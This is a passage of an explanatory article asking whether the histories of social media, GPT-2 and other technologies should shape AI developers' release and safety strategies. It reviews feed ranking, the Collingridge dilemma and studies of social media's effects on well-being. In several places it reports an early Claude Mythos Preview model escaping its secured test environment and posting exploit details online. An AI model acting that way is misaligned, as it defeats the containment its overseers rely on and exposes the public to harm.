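# Whether the harms of past technologies should guide AI developers' safety strategy

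## The question and the terms it uses

Each time an AI developer finishes a new model, it has to decide whether to release the model to everyone, limit it to a few customers or wait. People who argue about that decision often appeal to history. Critics of the industry, former employees and some of the companies' own leaders say that AI must not repeat the mistakes of social media, tobacco or other industries. Others reply that these comparisons misread the histories, or that AI differs too much from earlier technologies for the comparisons to be useful. The dispute most directly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

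On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Six days earlier, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast.

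Suppose one of these models is ready, and the company must choose whether to release it to everyone now. The history of social media suggests waiting. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief executive at the time, drew that lesson in a discussion in Athens, which the Greek Prime Minister's Office published as *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis' conversation with Demis Hassabis* (2025). He said that social media companies had moved ahead before understanding the second- and third-order effects, and that with AI he wanted "as much understanding about these systems before they're deployed really widely".

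The history of GPT-2, an early text-generating model, suggests that developers should release their models. OpenAI withheld the full model in February 2019 for fear of misuse, then published it nine months later, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI's later statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, cites the episode as an example of "outsized caution" and argues that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

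Facebook and GPT-2 are both used here as precedents, meaning past technologies whose history someone offers as a reason for acting in a certain way on AI. A precedent can be an earlier AI system, as GPT-2 is. An argument from precedent depends on two claims: that the past events happened as described, and that the new case resembles the old one in the respect that matters. Either claim can be false on its own. Neither Facebook's history nor GPT-2's contains any information about the particular model now awaiting release, so each is relevant to that model only if the resemblance holds.

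### What a developer decides

Release is only one of the choices that make up a developer's safety strategy. Before release, the developer must also decide how large a model to build, when to start training it and what behaviour to teach it. Training and release are easily confused, as press coverage of Amodei's essay shows. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described a pause on release, as Eadicicco did. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay in training, and a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) put the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January. The delay applied to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Delaying training postpones the existence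 of a more capable model, whereas pausing release keeps a finished model from the public but may let the developer's own staff go on using it.

Developers also choose what to test, when to test it, and what result would stop a launch. OpenAI says it runs evaluations throughout training and deployment and brings in outsiders for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Developers must also decide how to release a system. OpenAI's statement lists several options short of general availability, including releasing the system in a constrained environment, limiting access to trusted users, and publishing tools that an AI has developed instead of the AI itself. A developer can also go further than general availability by publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), which lets anyone who downloads them modify the model.

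The business model belongs on the list because it determines what the company earns from each extra hour of use. A product funded by advertising makes more money when people stay longer, while a flat monthly subscription has no such direct link. Disclosure covers what the developer tells outsiders. For GPT-2, OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

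### Two meanings of "scale"

Arguments about whether safety or growth should come first often depend on the meaning of "scale", which people in the industry use for both the number of users and the size of models. Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023) uses Facebook, which grew to 3 billion users, as its example of the first meaning. OpenAI used the second when it called GPT-2 a "direct scale-up" of its predecessor, because GPT-2 had more than ten times the parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on more than ten times the data.

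A company can move fast in building larger models and still be cautious about releasing them. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it built a larger model, GPT-2, and kept it from the public. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at breaking into software. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that in one test on flaws in Firefox, the previous Claude model produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic gave access only to eleven named partners and about forty other organisations. Capability is not the same as size, but developers enlarge models to make them more capable. A company could also do the opposite and stop training larger models while putting an old one on every phone.

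A scale-first strategy means increasing the number of users, the size of models, or both before the main safety questions are settled. A safety-first strategy delays growth or release until the developer has met stated safety conditions. The type of growth matters because Facebook's history is mostly about growth in users, which makes it much less useful for deciding whether to train a larger model. Limiting the number of users also does not remove every risk from the model itself. The Decoder reports that during internal use, when the model had no public users, an early version of Mythos Preview escaped a secured test environment, reached the internet and posted details of its exploit on public websites.

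### Releasing in steps

Iterative deployment means releasing successive systems and applying what is learned from the use of each one to the next. OpenAI gives three reasons for it: the company learns about safety and misuse, society gets time to adapt, and people get the benefits sooner. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Time in 2023 that society could cope with increasingly powerful AI if releases were, in the magazine's words, "safe and incremental".

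How public the use has to be is a separate question. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving a model built for long-running tasks to a limited group inside the company. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. This is evidence for iterative deployment, as the company says, but the public played no part in it, so it is weak support for releasing a model to everyone.

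Staged release now means giving a system to a small or selected group before everyone else. When OpenAI adopted the phrase for GPT-2, it meant publishing a family of models over time, smaller ones first, with a pause after each to assess the effects. An example of the current sense is Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 in 2026, after two months of restricted access to Mythos Preview. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Fable 5 as a version for general use that limits what users can do. A developer can practise staged release, which widens the audience for a single system, without practising iterative deployment, which concerns the sequence from one system to the next, and vice versa.

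### How a feed ranks posts

The social media precedent rests largely on the feed, the software that decides which posts a user sees. Engagement optimisation means tuning a product so that people spend more time on it or return more often. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained how feeds do this in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

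The system first narrows the available posts to a few hundred candidates. It then predicts how likely the user is to respond to each one, mainly from how similar users responded to similar posts. Past behaviour is the most important input. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos. The system combines its predictions into a score for each post, sorts the posts from highest to lowest, and then makes some adjustments, for instance to stop one prolific account from filling the screen. Whatever the user does next becomes data for later predictions.

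The score is usually a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is the predicted probability of an action, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. X, formerly Twitter, has published code for a feed of this type. According to the trade site PPC Land, it predicts fifteen kinds of action, including negative ones such as blocking an author or reporting a post.

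The ranking depends on what the company chooses to predict. In an invented example, the system expects 30 per cent of users like this one to click on the first of two videos and watch for two minutes on average, for an expected watch time of 0.6 minutes. It expects only 10 per cent to click on the second but to watch for ten minutes, for an expected watch time of 1.0 minutes. Switching from ranking by clicks to ranking by watch time would therefore move the second video above the first. Narayanan writes that YouTube made this switch in 2012 because ranking by clicks had filled the site with lurid thumbnails.

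Neither number measures what the user values, or even what the company ultimately wants. A platform may care about advertising revenue, contented users or civic goals, but it has no good way to trace any of these back to the choice of a single post. Clicks and viewing time are available immediately for every post, so platforms use them instead. Someone who watches until three in the morning and regrets it is still recorded as a success. Practitioners writing in Lawfare question the common assumption that companies rank for engagement at their users' expense, and Narayanan himself notes that developers know the measure's limits and correct for some of them. The mechanism alone does not show how much harm feeds have done, which has to be established with evidence.

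### "Move fast and break things"

People often sum up how Facebook built its product with the company's old motto, "move fast and break things". Mark Zuckerberg wrote in his 2012 letter to investors, which CBS News reprinted, that moving fast lets a company build more and learn faster, and that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough". Andrew Bosworth, a long-serving Facebook executive, later complained in *Move Fast, Break Things Explained* that people often misunderstood the phrase. On his account, a company should be willing to break its own successful product. He compares the company to a hiker who reaches a summit, sees higher mountains beyond it and has to go down into the valley to reach them. Facebook took that risk when it opened a network for college students to everybody, since the students might have left.

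Most critics now use "move fast and break things" to mean releasing a technology first and fixing its problems later, which is how Time's profile of Hassabis explains the phrase. According to the profile, this culture helped Facebook grow but left it entirely unprepared for disinformation, hate speech and incitement to genocide on its platform.

Facebook dropped the motto "Move fast and break things" because fixing bugs "was slowing us down", Zuckerberg said in remarks that the AP reported. At a developer conference on 30 April 2014, he replaced it with "Move fast with stable infra" (infrastructure) (The Next Web, 2014). He also promised outside developers that the company would repair major bugs within 48 hours. The "things" in 2014 were pieces of software, but critics who apply the motto to AI mean people and institutions, which nobody can promise to repair that quickly.

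### The Collingridge dilemma

Scholars of technology policy call the difficulty of fixing a technology after its release the "dilemma of control". David Collingridge set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes his formulation: early on, when people could still control a technology, they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

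Technologies become harder to control for social as well as technical reasons. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes people and institutions adjusting their behaviour around a technology until there are groups with an interest in keeping it. A social media feed with billions of users, and many businesses that depend on it for customers, fits this description.

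If some harms become visible only in use, a developer that waits keeps control but learns little about them, while one that releases to everyone learns more but may lose the power to act on it. The dilemma therefore does not advise waiting. Collingridge's own remedies fall between these two options. Genus and Stirling list several: keep options open, choose technologies that tolerate error, prevent any one technology from becoming entrenched, and prefer decisions that people can later correct. He also favoured systems made of many small units over a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling think scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. Iterative deployment and staged release are both attempts to gain knowledge while change is still easy, and whether they succeed depends on how quickly a released system becomes hard to withdraw.

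### Three answers

People who think the precedents call for caution accept both the accounts of past harms and the comparison with AI. Hassabis is the clearest example among the heads of frontier developers. Instead of Facebook's motto, "move fast and break things," he proposes using the scientific method, with as much foresight as possible before wide deployment.

Others hold that people misread the precedents, an objection that can favour either side. Bosworth uses it to defend Facebook's culture of speed. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, uses it to defend caution. Fortune (2025) reports that he accused OpenAI of rewriting the history "in a concerning way" by presenting its withholding of GPT-2 as excessive caution.

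The remaining answer is that AI is too different from past technologies for any precedent to guide developers. One reason, given in Time's article on Altman, is that engineers wrote earlier software for specific purposes, whereas people discover what a machine learning system can do only after building it. Taken strictly, this answer rules out reassuring precedents as well as alarming ones. OpenAI accepts a mild form of it even for comparisons between one AI system and the next, writing in its statement of principles that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems".

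## Whether social media is a good comparison for AI

Most writers who compare AI with social media address lawmakers. But developers can act on many of the same lessons without a law, because they choose how to charge for a product, what to train it to do and which outsiders may inspect it.

### What a comparison has to show

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the usual form of an argument from analogy. One thing, the source, resembles another, the target, in some known respects. The source also has a further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. Here social media is the source, AI is the target, and the further feature is usually a harm, such as the spread of misinformation.

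Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge such an argument, because many resemblances are irrelevant. In an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, cited in the encyclopedia, being the same colour follows the same logical rules among swans as being congruent does among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. Social media and AI both spread quickly, and *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Fast growth leaves a developer less time to correct a mistake, but it is not evidence that the developer has made one.

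In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions for arguments by analogy. Under her causal condition, the features that the source and the target share must be causally connected to the feature being inferred. Under her no-essential-difference condition, the argument fails if the target lacks something that was essential to causing that feature in the source.

British court cases in the encyclopedia show how one difference between cases can change the outcome. In 1932 the House of Lords held a ginger beer manufacturer liable after a customer fell ill from a dead snail in a bottle that the customer had no chance to examine. A later court applied the same principle to engineers whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. The principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he could have examined the crane and already knew about its defects.

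Critics argue that social media feeds harm people because advertising revenue rises with the time people spend, so companies rank posts by expected engagement, and the ranking promotes harmful material. To predict the same harm from a chatbot, a critic needs to show that revenue rises with use, that training rewards whatever keeps people talking, and that the result harms people. The comparison can hold for some harms and not others.

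Hesse's causal condition is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, and he suggested that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal connection between the shared properties and the attraction to points, but he concluded only that somebody should run the experiment. A comparison can justify a test even when it is too weak to justify a belief. A developer therefore needs much less evidence from social media to decide to test a chatbot for flattery than to decide never to release it.

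### Sanders and Schneier's five attributes

The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in detail for the comparison in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI That We Made with Social Media*, published in 2024 on the blog Schneier on Security. They name five attributes of social media that have harmed society and that they think AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolisation.

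They write that advertising became the internet's business model partly by accident, because early users expected free access and had no easy way to make very small payments. Advertising led social media companies to put engagement above everything else. In 2024, they expected AI companies to come under pressure to put advertisements into conversations, where users would struggle to tell whether a chatbot had recommended a product on its merits or because the manufacturer had paid. OpenAI now shows advertisements to some ChatGPT users, as Luca Belli, a former Twitter employee, points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026).

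OpenAI has the same motive to prolong conversations with those users as a social network has to prolong visits. Advertising may not be the only such motive. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* argues that a chatbot's friendliness drives engagement and revenue, as it does on social media.

Advertising leads to surveillance because advertisers pay more to reach people the platform has more data on. Sanders and Schneier cite a Consumer Reports analysis that found more than 2,200 companies track the average Facebook user's web activity on Facebook's behalf. A chatbot operator could charge advertisers extra to target people based on their past conversations. A personal assistant also needs a lot of information about its user to be useful, and people may trust it as they would a friend. AI products therefore collect more revealing information in ordinary use than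 social media does, and this difference makes the comparison stronger.

Virality is a much weaker match. On a social network, any user can reach a huge audience within minutes, and the company gains by showing people whatever they are most likely to click on and share, which is often outrageous or false. A chatbot's answer goes to one person. Sanders and Schneier's examples are about AI supplying material to social media. They mention a network of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts, discovered by Indiana University researchers, that appeared to run on ChatGPT. This use is harmful, and a developer can try to prevent it, but the social network's own mechanism still spreads the posts.

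Both social media and AI assistants can lock users in, but for different reasons. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, and persuading everyone to leave together is nearly impossible. People may stay with an AI assistant because it has learned their habits, or because they have become attached to it. Exporting a list of friends does not move the friends, but a user who can export what an assistant has learned can leave alone. Sanders and Schneier (2025) call for this kind of export in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, though it would do little for someone who regards the chatbot as a companion.

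Sanders and Schneier's case for monopolisation relies on network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people join. These effects make a few platforms dominant, lock-in keeps them dominant, and the platforms then exploit their users. But a chatbot does not obviously become more useful to someone because their friends also use it. OpenAI's GPT Store, where customers could charge one another for custom versions of its software, is a better candidate for network effects, since sellers go where buyers are. Sanders and Schneier also point to OpenAI's valuation, which reached about $90 billion within a year of ChatGPT's launch. A high valuation shows that investors expect large profits, but it is compatible with fierce competition.

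So advertising and surveillance pass the test wherever the business model is the same, lock-in passes in a modified form, and virality and monopolisation mostly fail. In April 2026, Schneier repeated the warning in *AI Chatbots and Trust* and said the stakes are higher with AI because it will also affect how people design products, write laws and diagnose diseases. That may be a good reason to worry more about AI, but it also weakens the comparison, because the history of social media contains little evidence about diagnosing disease or designing products.

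### When the company writes the content

In *Position: Generative AI Regulation Can Learn from Social Media Regulation* (2025), the communication scholar Ruth Appel compares generative AI and social media by their affordances, meaning what each allows people to do, and acknowledges both similarities and differences. One of her examples is political bias, which AI companies have been accused of, as social media companies were before them.

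She draws four recommendations from that history:

- counter bias, and the perception of bias, through transparency, oversight boards, access for researchers and democratic input
- address specific concerns such as young people's wellbeing and the integrity of elections, and invest in trust and safety, the industry's name for the teams that deal with abuse and harmful content
- promote computational social science, which studies society through large sets of data
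- take a more global perspective

Appel concludes that learning from social media can save time and prevent avoidable mistakes. This requires less similarity between the two technologies than a prediction that AI will cause the same harms would. Her bias example shows why their specific features still matter. Social media companies are usually accused of bias for removing or demoting somebody's posts, while chatbot developers are accused of it for sentences their own systems wrote. An oversight board can review a decision to remove a post, but no board could review every answer a chatbot gives, so a developer that borrowed the idea would have to have the board review the rules behind the answers.

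Paolo Carozza and Suzanne Nossel, members of the Oversight Board that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, say the main difference between social media and AI is who creates the content. In *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (2025), they explain that an American law, Section 230, generally shields platforms from liability for what users post. They write that most legal experts expect AI companies to have no similar protection for what chatbots produce. A solar contractor in Minnesota has already sued over false AI-generated reports that it had been accused of deceptive sales practices.

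Part of the usual explanation for social media's harms is that they fell on people other than the companies. If courts make AI companies pay damages for what their chatbots write, those companies will have a financial reason for caution that Facebook lacked. That reason is weaker when nobody can trace the harm to a particular answer, as with a slow change in someone's mood or opinions.

Carozza and Nossel nevertheless think that AI companies have been slow to learn from social media moderation. Meta's published rules for its social networks are roughly 80 pages long, while its use policy for Meta AI is just over three. Carozza and Nossel want users to be able to object to a false or harmful answer, get a reply and, in severe cases, reach a person.

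Another difference is that a feed predicts what a person will do with existing posts, while a chatbot produces new text. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that generative AI's training, outputs and supply chain do not fit the assumptions behind existing rules. The supply chain matters most for developers. Facebook built its ranking system and ran the product that used it, whereas a frontier developer may sell its model to another company, which builds a companion app and tunes it to keep people talking. The developer can set terms for its customers, but it does not make every decision that leads to harm.

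Not everyone accepts that AI and social media are separate kinds of technology. Abiri (2024), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, treats generative AI as the next stage of the media that search engines and social platforms created, and proposes adapting social media remedies to it. An article in the Miami Herald questions the hope that chatbots will spread expertise and moderate people's views where feeds spread outrage. It argues that an incentive to flatter users could make chatbots worse than feeds, because chatbots adapt to each user in real time and people trust them more. Which outcome occurs will depend heavily on what developers choose to reward in training.

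### Belli's lessons from inside Twitter

In 2017 Belli co-founded what became Twitter's team for machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability. Writing in November 2026, he drew three lessons for chatbots, on outside auditing, privacy and incentives.

The lesson on auditing is that companies can open their data to researchers and then close it again. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. In 2023, Twitter ended free academic access to its data and began charging up to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring Facebook and Instagram. Nothing in the United States required the companies to keep providing access, whereas the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to certain data.

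AI developers now test their own systems. Belli says that even the most meaningful laws on such testing, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, mainly let the company choose the method, define the harmful behaviour and publish the result without outside confirmation. A company that controls the evidence about its own product can withhold whatever would embarrass it, whether the product is a social media feed or an AI model.

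Chatbots are harder to inspect than social media feeds. An outsider can study a feed by collecting what it displays, at least for public profiles. Only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation, so an outside auditor may have to ask users to donate theirs. Belli prefers Europe's approach to food, where the law defines "safe" and public authorities check samples. A developer acting alone could copy part of this by signing contracts that guarantee auditors access for a fixed period, even after an unfavourable result.

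On privacy, Belli compares what social media companies infer about people with what people tell chatbots. A platform may guess that someone who looks at many pictures of dogs owns one, and show them ads for a vet. A chatbot user may state a medical condition, or a secret they have told no one else. Privacy laws for social media came after companies had built businesses on personal data. An AI developer that does not yet depend on advertising can still rule out using conversations to target ads, and will find this much harder once it relies on the revenue.

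Belli's lesson on incentives begins with the "rabbit holes" that researchers and commentators blamed on engagement-optimised feeds. Isola (2026) reports in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that on 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced such effects. The Commission is concerned that repeated recommendations of similar videos can lead users through harmful sequences on subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. A chatbot has no stock of videos to recommend, so its equivalent would be a long conversation in which each reply encourages the user's last remark. A developer can look for that pattern before release with simulated users.

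### Would better early decisions have been possible?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, rejects this line of argument. ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* (January 2025) says that people who want to regulate AI early assume that early rules would have made social media better. It argues that they cannot know this, because Americans disagree about what "better" means. Some would have wanted platforms to remove more controversial content, and others less. A ban on targeted advertising might have protected privacy but forced people to pay for subscriptions. A ban on children might have kept them safe but deprived them of friendships and educational opportunities.

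Agreement on goals would not have been enough either. Congress has long debated a national privacy law and remains stuck on details such as whether individuals may sue. Laws that pass can also do harm, and ITIF cites rules against online sex trafficking that put sex workers in danger. ITIF also argues that nobody in the early days of social media could have predicted what it would become, just as nobody can now predict AI in twenty years. In its view, companies learned from their mistakes and improved, while premature rules could cost the United States a great deal of money and delay benefits in health care, education and accessibility.

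Tappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that to find out whether a flattering chatbot does harm, researchers must compare it with whatever people would otherwise have used, which they may not know. Researchers face the same problem with social media, because they may not know what would have happened if Facebook had ranked posts differently.

But ITIF's conclusion conflicts with its own concessions that Congress should have passed a privacy law years ago and that companies could have learned faster and avoided some mistakes. At least some better decisions were therefore available. Much of the objection also concerns legislation, which companies don't need in order to change what a social media feed ranks for, as Mark Zuckerberg could at Facebook, or to open AI systems to researchers. Disagreement about goals is a reason to give researchers that access, since people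 who disagree about whether a product harms children can at least study the same data.

A more specific answer to the objection about hindsight is that an argument can use evidence that existed when people made the decision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on which Appel also worked, limits its case studies to moments when a different rule could have changed the outcome, and relies partly on documents from the time. On internet security, it cites a 1976 article that documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974 and suggested ways to make systems more secure. The article appeared twelve years before the first major attack on the network. For social media, this kind of argument requires showing what a company knew when it chose what to rank, which is harder than showing that things later went wrong.

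### Harms that no single product causes

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, accepts that smartphones and social media may have done great harm. In *AI Is Not A Product*, he argues that if phones caused a decline in teenagers' mental health, the harm came from many devices and services spreading among children, together with the design of recommendation algorithms, rather than from any single release, such as the first iPhone or one app. In that case, a regulator who had examined each product separately would have approved them all.

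Leicht expects AI to repeat this pattern on a larger scale. The effects of AI therapists, romantic partners and advisers will depend on how many people use them and what those people stop doing as a result, which no test of a single product can show. Judging products one at a time also hides trade-offs, because the general knowledge that makes a model a good tutor can also make it useful to a criminal. And it leaves out models that a company runs internally and has not released, such as the early version of Claude Mythos Preview that escaped its test environment. Leicht would rather aim policy at the companies that build AI and at inputs such as computing power, even if this allows some preventable harms.

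Developers can't count on a thorough test before launch to spare them Facebook's mistakes. A test that detects that a chatbot flatters people still can't show what happens to friendship in a country where millions of people talk to one every evening.

The objection is less damaging to lessons about design, since Leicht himself includes recommendation algorithms among the possible causes. Even if many products contribute to a harm, each company decides how much its own product adds, and a company with a large share of the users decides a large part of the total. A developer can also keep measuring its product's effects after release by following the same users for months and comparing them with people who use the product less or not at all. Studying people who use several companies' products, as teenagers did with phones and apps, requires outside researchers with access to data from all those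 companies. A developer's safety rules can also cover internal use, which answers part of Leicht's complaint without any change in policy.

### Systems that act

A social media feed can only select what to show people, so any harm comes through what they then think or do. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, can delete files, spend money or break into a computer. Vykhrest, who worked on safety at TikTok, calls the potential harm "qualitatively different" for this reason. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes AI systems as actors whose effects nobody can fully predict or attribute to any one person. Leicht adds that agents may serve many users at once, or follow instructions so vague that nobody can tell whose wishes they carried out.

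The comparison with social media fails Hesse's conditions here because no feed has broken into a server to pursue a goal. The history of feeds is therefore no evidence about how often AI agents will do so or how to stop them.

Other histories may be closer to AI than that of social media. Bommasani and colleagues recount that in 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant only to count the machines connected to the internet. It copied itself between machines in a way he had not intended, and he tried to shut it off but failed. Within a day it had compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of all connected machines. A shared cause is much more plausible here, because AI could also act on other computers, spread faster than its developers expected and be impossible to recall reliably. AI developers do have more control over deployment than the internet's designers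 did. They can also test in isolated environments, although the Mythos Preview escape showed that isolation can fail.

Vykhrest argues that some working habits transfer even where the harms do not. She recommends assessing risks while a product is still an idea, requiring a system to ask for the user's approval before certain actions, and watching for harms that nobody foresaw. She also recalls that social media companies took years to set up a formal way to share information about terrorist content, and AI developers could start sharing reports of agents' failures much sooner. She draws on long experience but gives no figures for how much these habits reduced harm, so they are better treated as sensible starting points than as proven remedies. Knowing where a comparison breaks down is also useful. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) found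 that scholars learned from nuclear history even when they concluded that a particular nuclear policy would not work for AI.

### Which lessons carry over

Social media's lessons about incentives apply to an AI product only if it earns money in a similar way. If it does, the developer has reason to avoid using conversations for advertising, to avoid rewarding the model for prolonging them, and to let users take their stored information elsewhere. These decisions are easiest to make before the revenue arrives. Social media's history is much less useful to a company that sells coding tools to businesses at a fixed price, though that company should still ask how its customers use the model.

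The lessons about measurement and outside access apply to AI with the fewest assumptions. They depend only on the company controlling the evidence about its product and having a reason to keep some of it private, which is as true of AI developers as it was of Facebook. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) finds that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting. Outside access is useful whether or not chatbots cause harm, because a company whose chatbot is harmless benefits when researchers can confirm it.

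Several proposed lessons from social media apply to AI only in part or not at all. Slowing the spread of viral posts is a job for social networks, and rules for removing users' posts do not determine what a developer's own model should write. The exodus problem, in which people stay on Facebook because their friends do, has no close equivalent for chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *To Move Forward with AI, Look to the Fight for Social Media* proposes extending many social media reforms to AI, but predicts that identity theft and cybersecurity will need new approaches. Developers also need a new approach to deciding whether to let an agent run unsupervised inside the company.

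## What research and court cases show about social media's harms

Most lessons people draw from social media depend on two separate claims, that it did harm and that the companies could have prevented it. Experiments and surveys can show whether Facebook made its users unhappier or more hostile to their political opponents, but not what the company knew. The evidence for that comes from its internal documents, and since 2026 juries have also considered it.

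### Does leaving social media make people happier?

Much of the research compares heavy and light users of social media. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 355,000 teenagers in the United States and Britain. Such surveys allow thousands of reasonable ways to define "well-being" and "use", so a researcher can pick the combination with the most striking result. Orben and Przybylski instead ran the analysis across the whole range. Digital technology use, which included television and games, explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

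A correlation of any size leaves the direction of cause open. Unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones more, or sociable and contented ones may. An experiment avoids the problem by letting chance decide who stops. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three fellow economists paid randomly chosen Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those who left reported well-being about 0.09 standard deviations higher than those who stayed. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average.)

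Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger version in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. It ran before the 2020 presidential election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. A randomly chosen 27 per cent of participants could earn $150 by staying off the platform for six weeks, and the rest could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week. Everyone therefore knew that the study was about leaving social media, which made them less likely to report feeling better merely because they expected to. Before and after, participants rated how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

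Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of mood to about the 52nd. For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite a review of 419 trials in which psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy improved well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations.

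The Instagram result is also less secure than the Facebook one. A writer in the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) correctly objected that it loses statistical significance after correction for the number of outcomes tested, as Allcott and colleagues report themselves. They tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and with that many tests some will look significant by luck. Taken alone, the Instagram result had a p-value of 0.016, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear 1.6 per cent of the time if leaving had no effect. After the correction, the comparable figure was 0.14, well above the limit of 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance, while the Facebook result stayed well below that limit.

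Phone-tracking data from about a quarter of the participants show that those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, while those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. So the experiment mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and the web, and it provides little evidence about life with less screen time. Fewer than one per cent of the people invited took part, and those who left did so while their friends stayed.

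### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Experiments that pay individuals to leave Facebook will miss some of the harm if Facebook hurts people partly by changing the social life around them. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) avoided this problem in *Social Media and Mental Health* by studying whole campuses. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges in stages before it admitted the general public in September 2006. The economists matched its arrival dates at 775 colleges with seventeen rounds of a national survey of student health.

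Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels:

effect = (change at colleges that got Facebook) − (change at colleges still waiting)

In an invented example, poor mental health rises from 10 to 14 points at a college with Facebook and from 8 to 10 at one without. The estimated effect of Facebook is 4 − 2 = 2 points. The estimate is right only if both colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook, an assumption known as parallel trends.

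Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival at colleges worsened their index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22 per cent of the effect of losing a job. This is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 per cent. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank. The researchers conclude that Facebook made students compare themselves unfavourably with others.

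*thefacebook and mental health trends* (Eckles, 2023), a post on a statistics blog, examines the parallel trends assumption. Dean Eckles, who has worked for both Facebook and Twitter, points out that the company began with elite universities and ended with many community colleges, rather than choosing colleges at random. Students in the first group already had worse mental health, by a margin about as large as the effect the study reports. The result also depends on including both extremes. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 with a standard error of 0.040, too uncertain to rule out zero. The authors replied that dropping the first group could bias the estimate downwards, because its students had the longest exposure and some of the highest risk. Eckles accepts that this may be so, but answers that the mental health of higher-risk students is also the most likely to have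 followed a different trend anyway.

The study is also limited because the Facebook of 2004 had no news feed, so any effect on students did not come from ranking posts for engagement. It supports the claim that a social network can harm mental health, but gives developers no evidence about optimizing for engagement, the mechanism that critics of AI most often warn against.

### How a small average can hide serious harm

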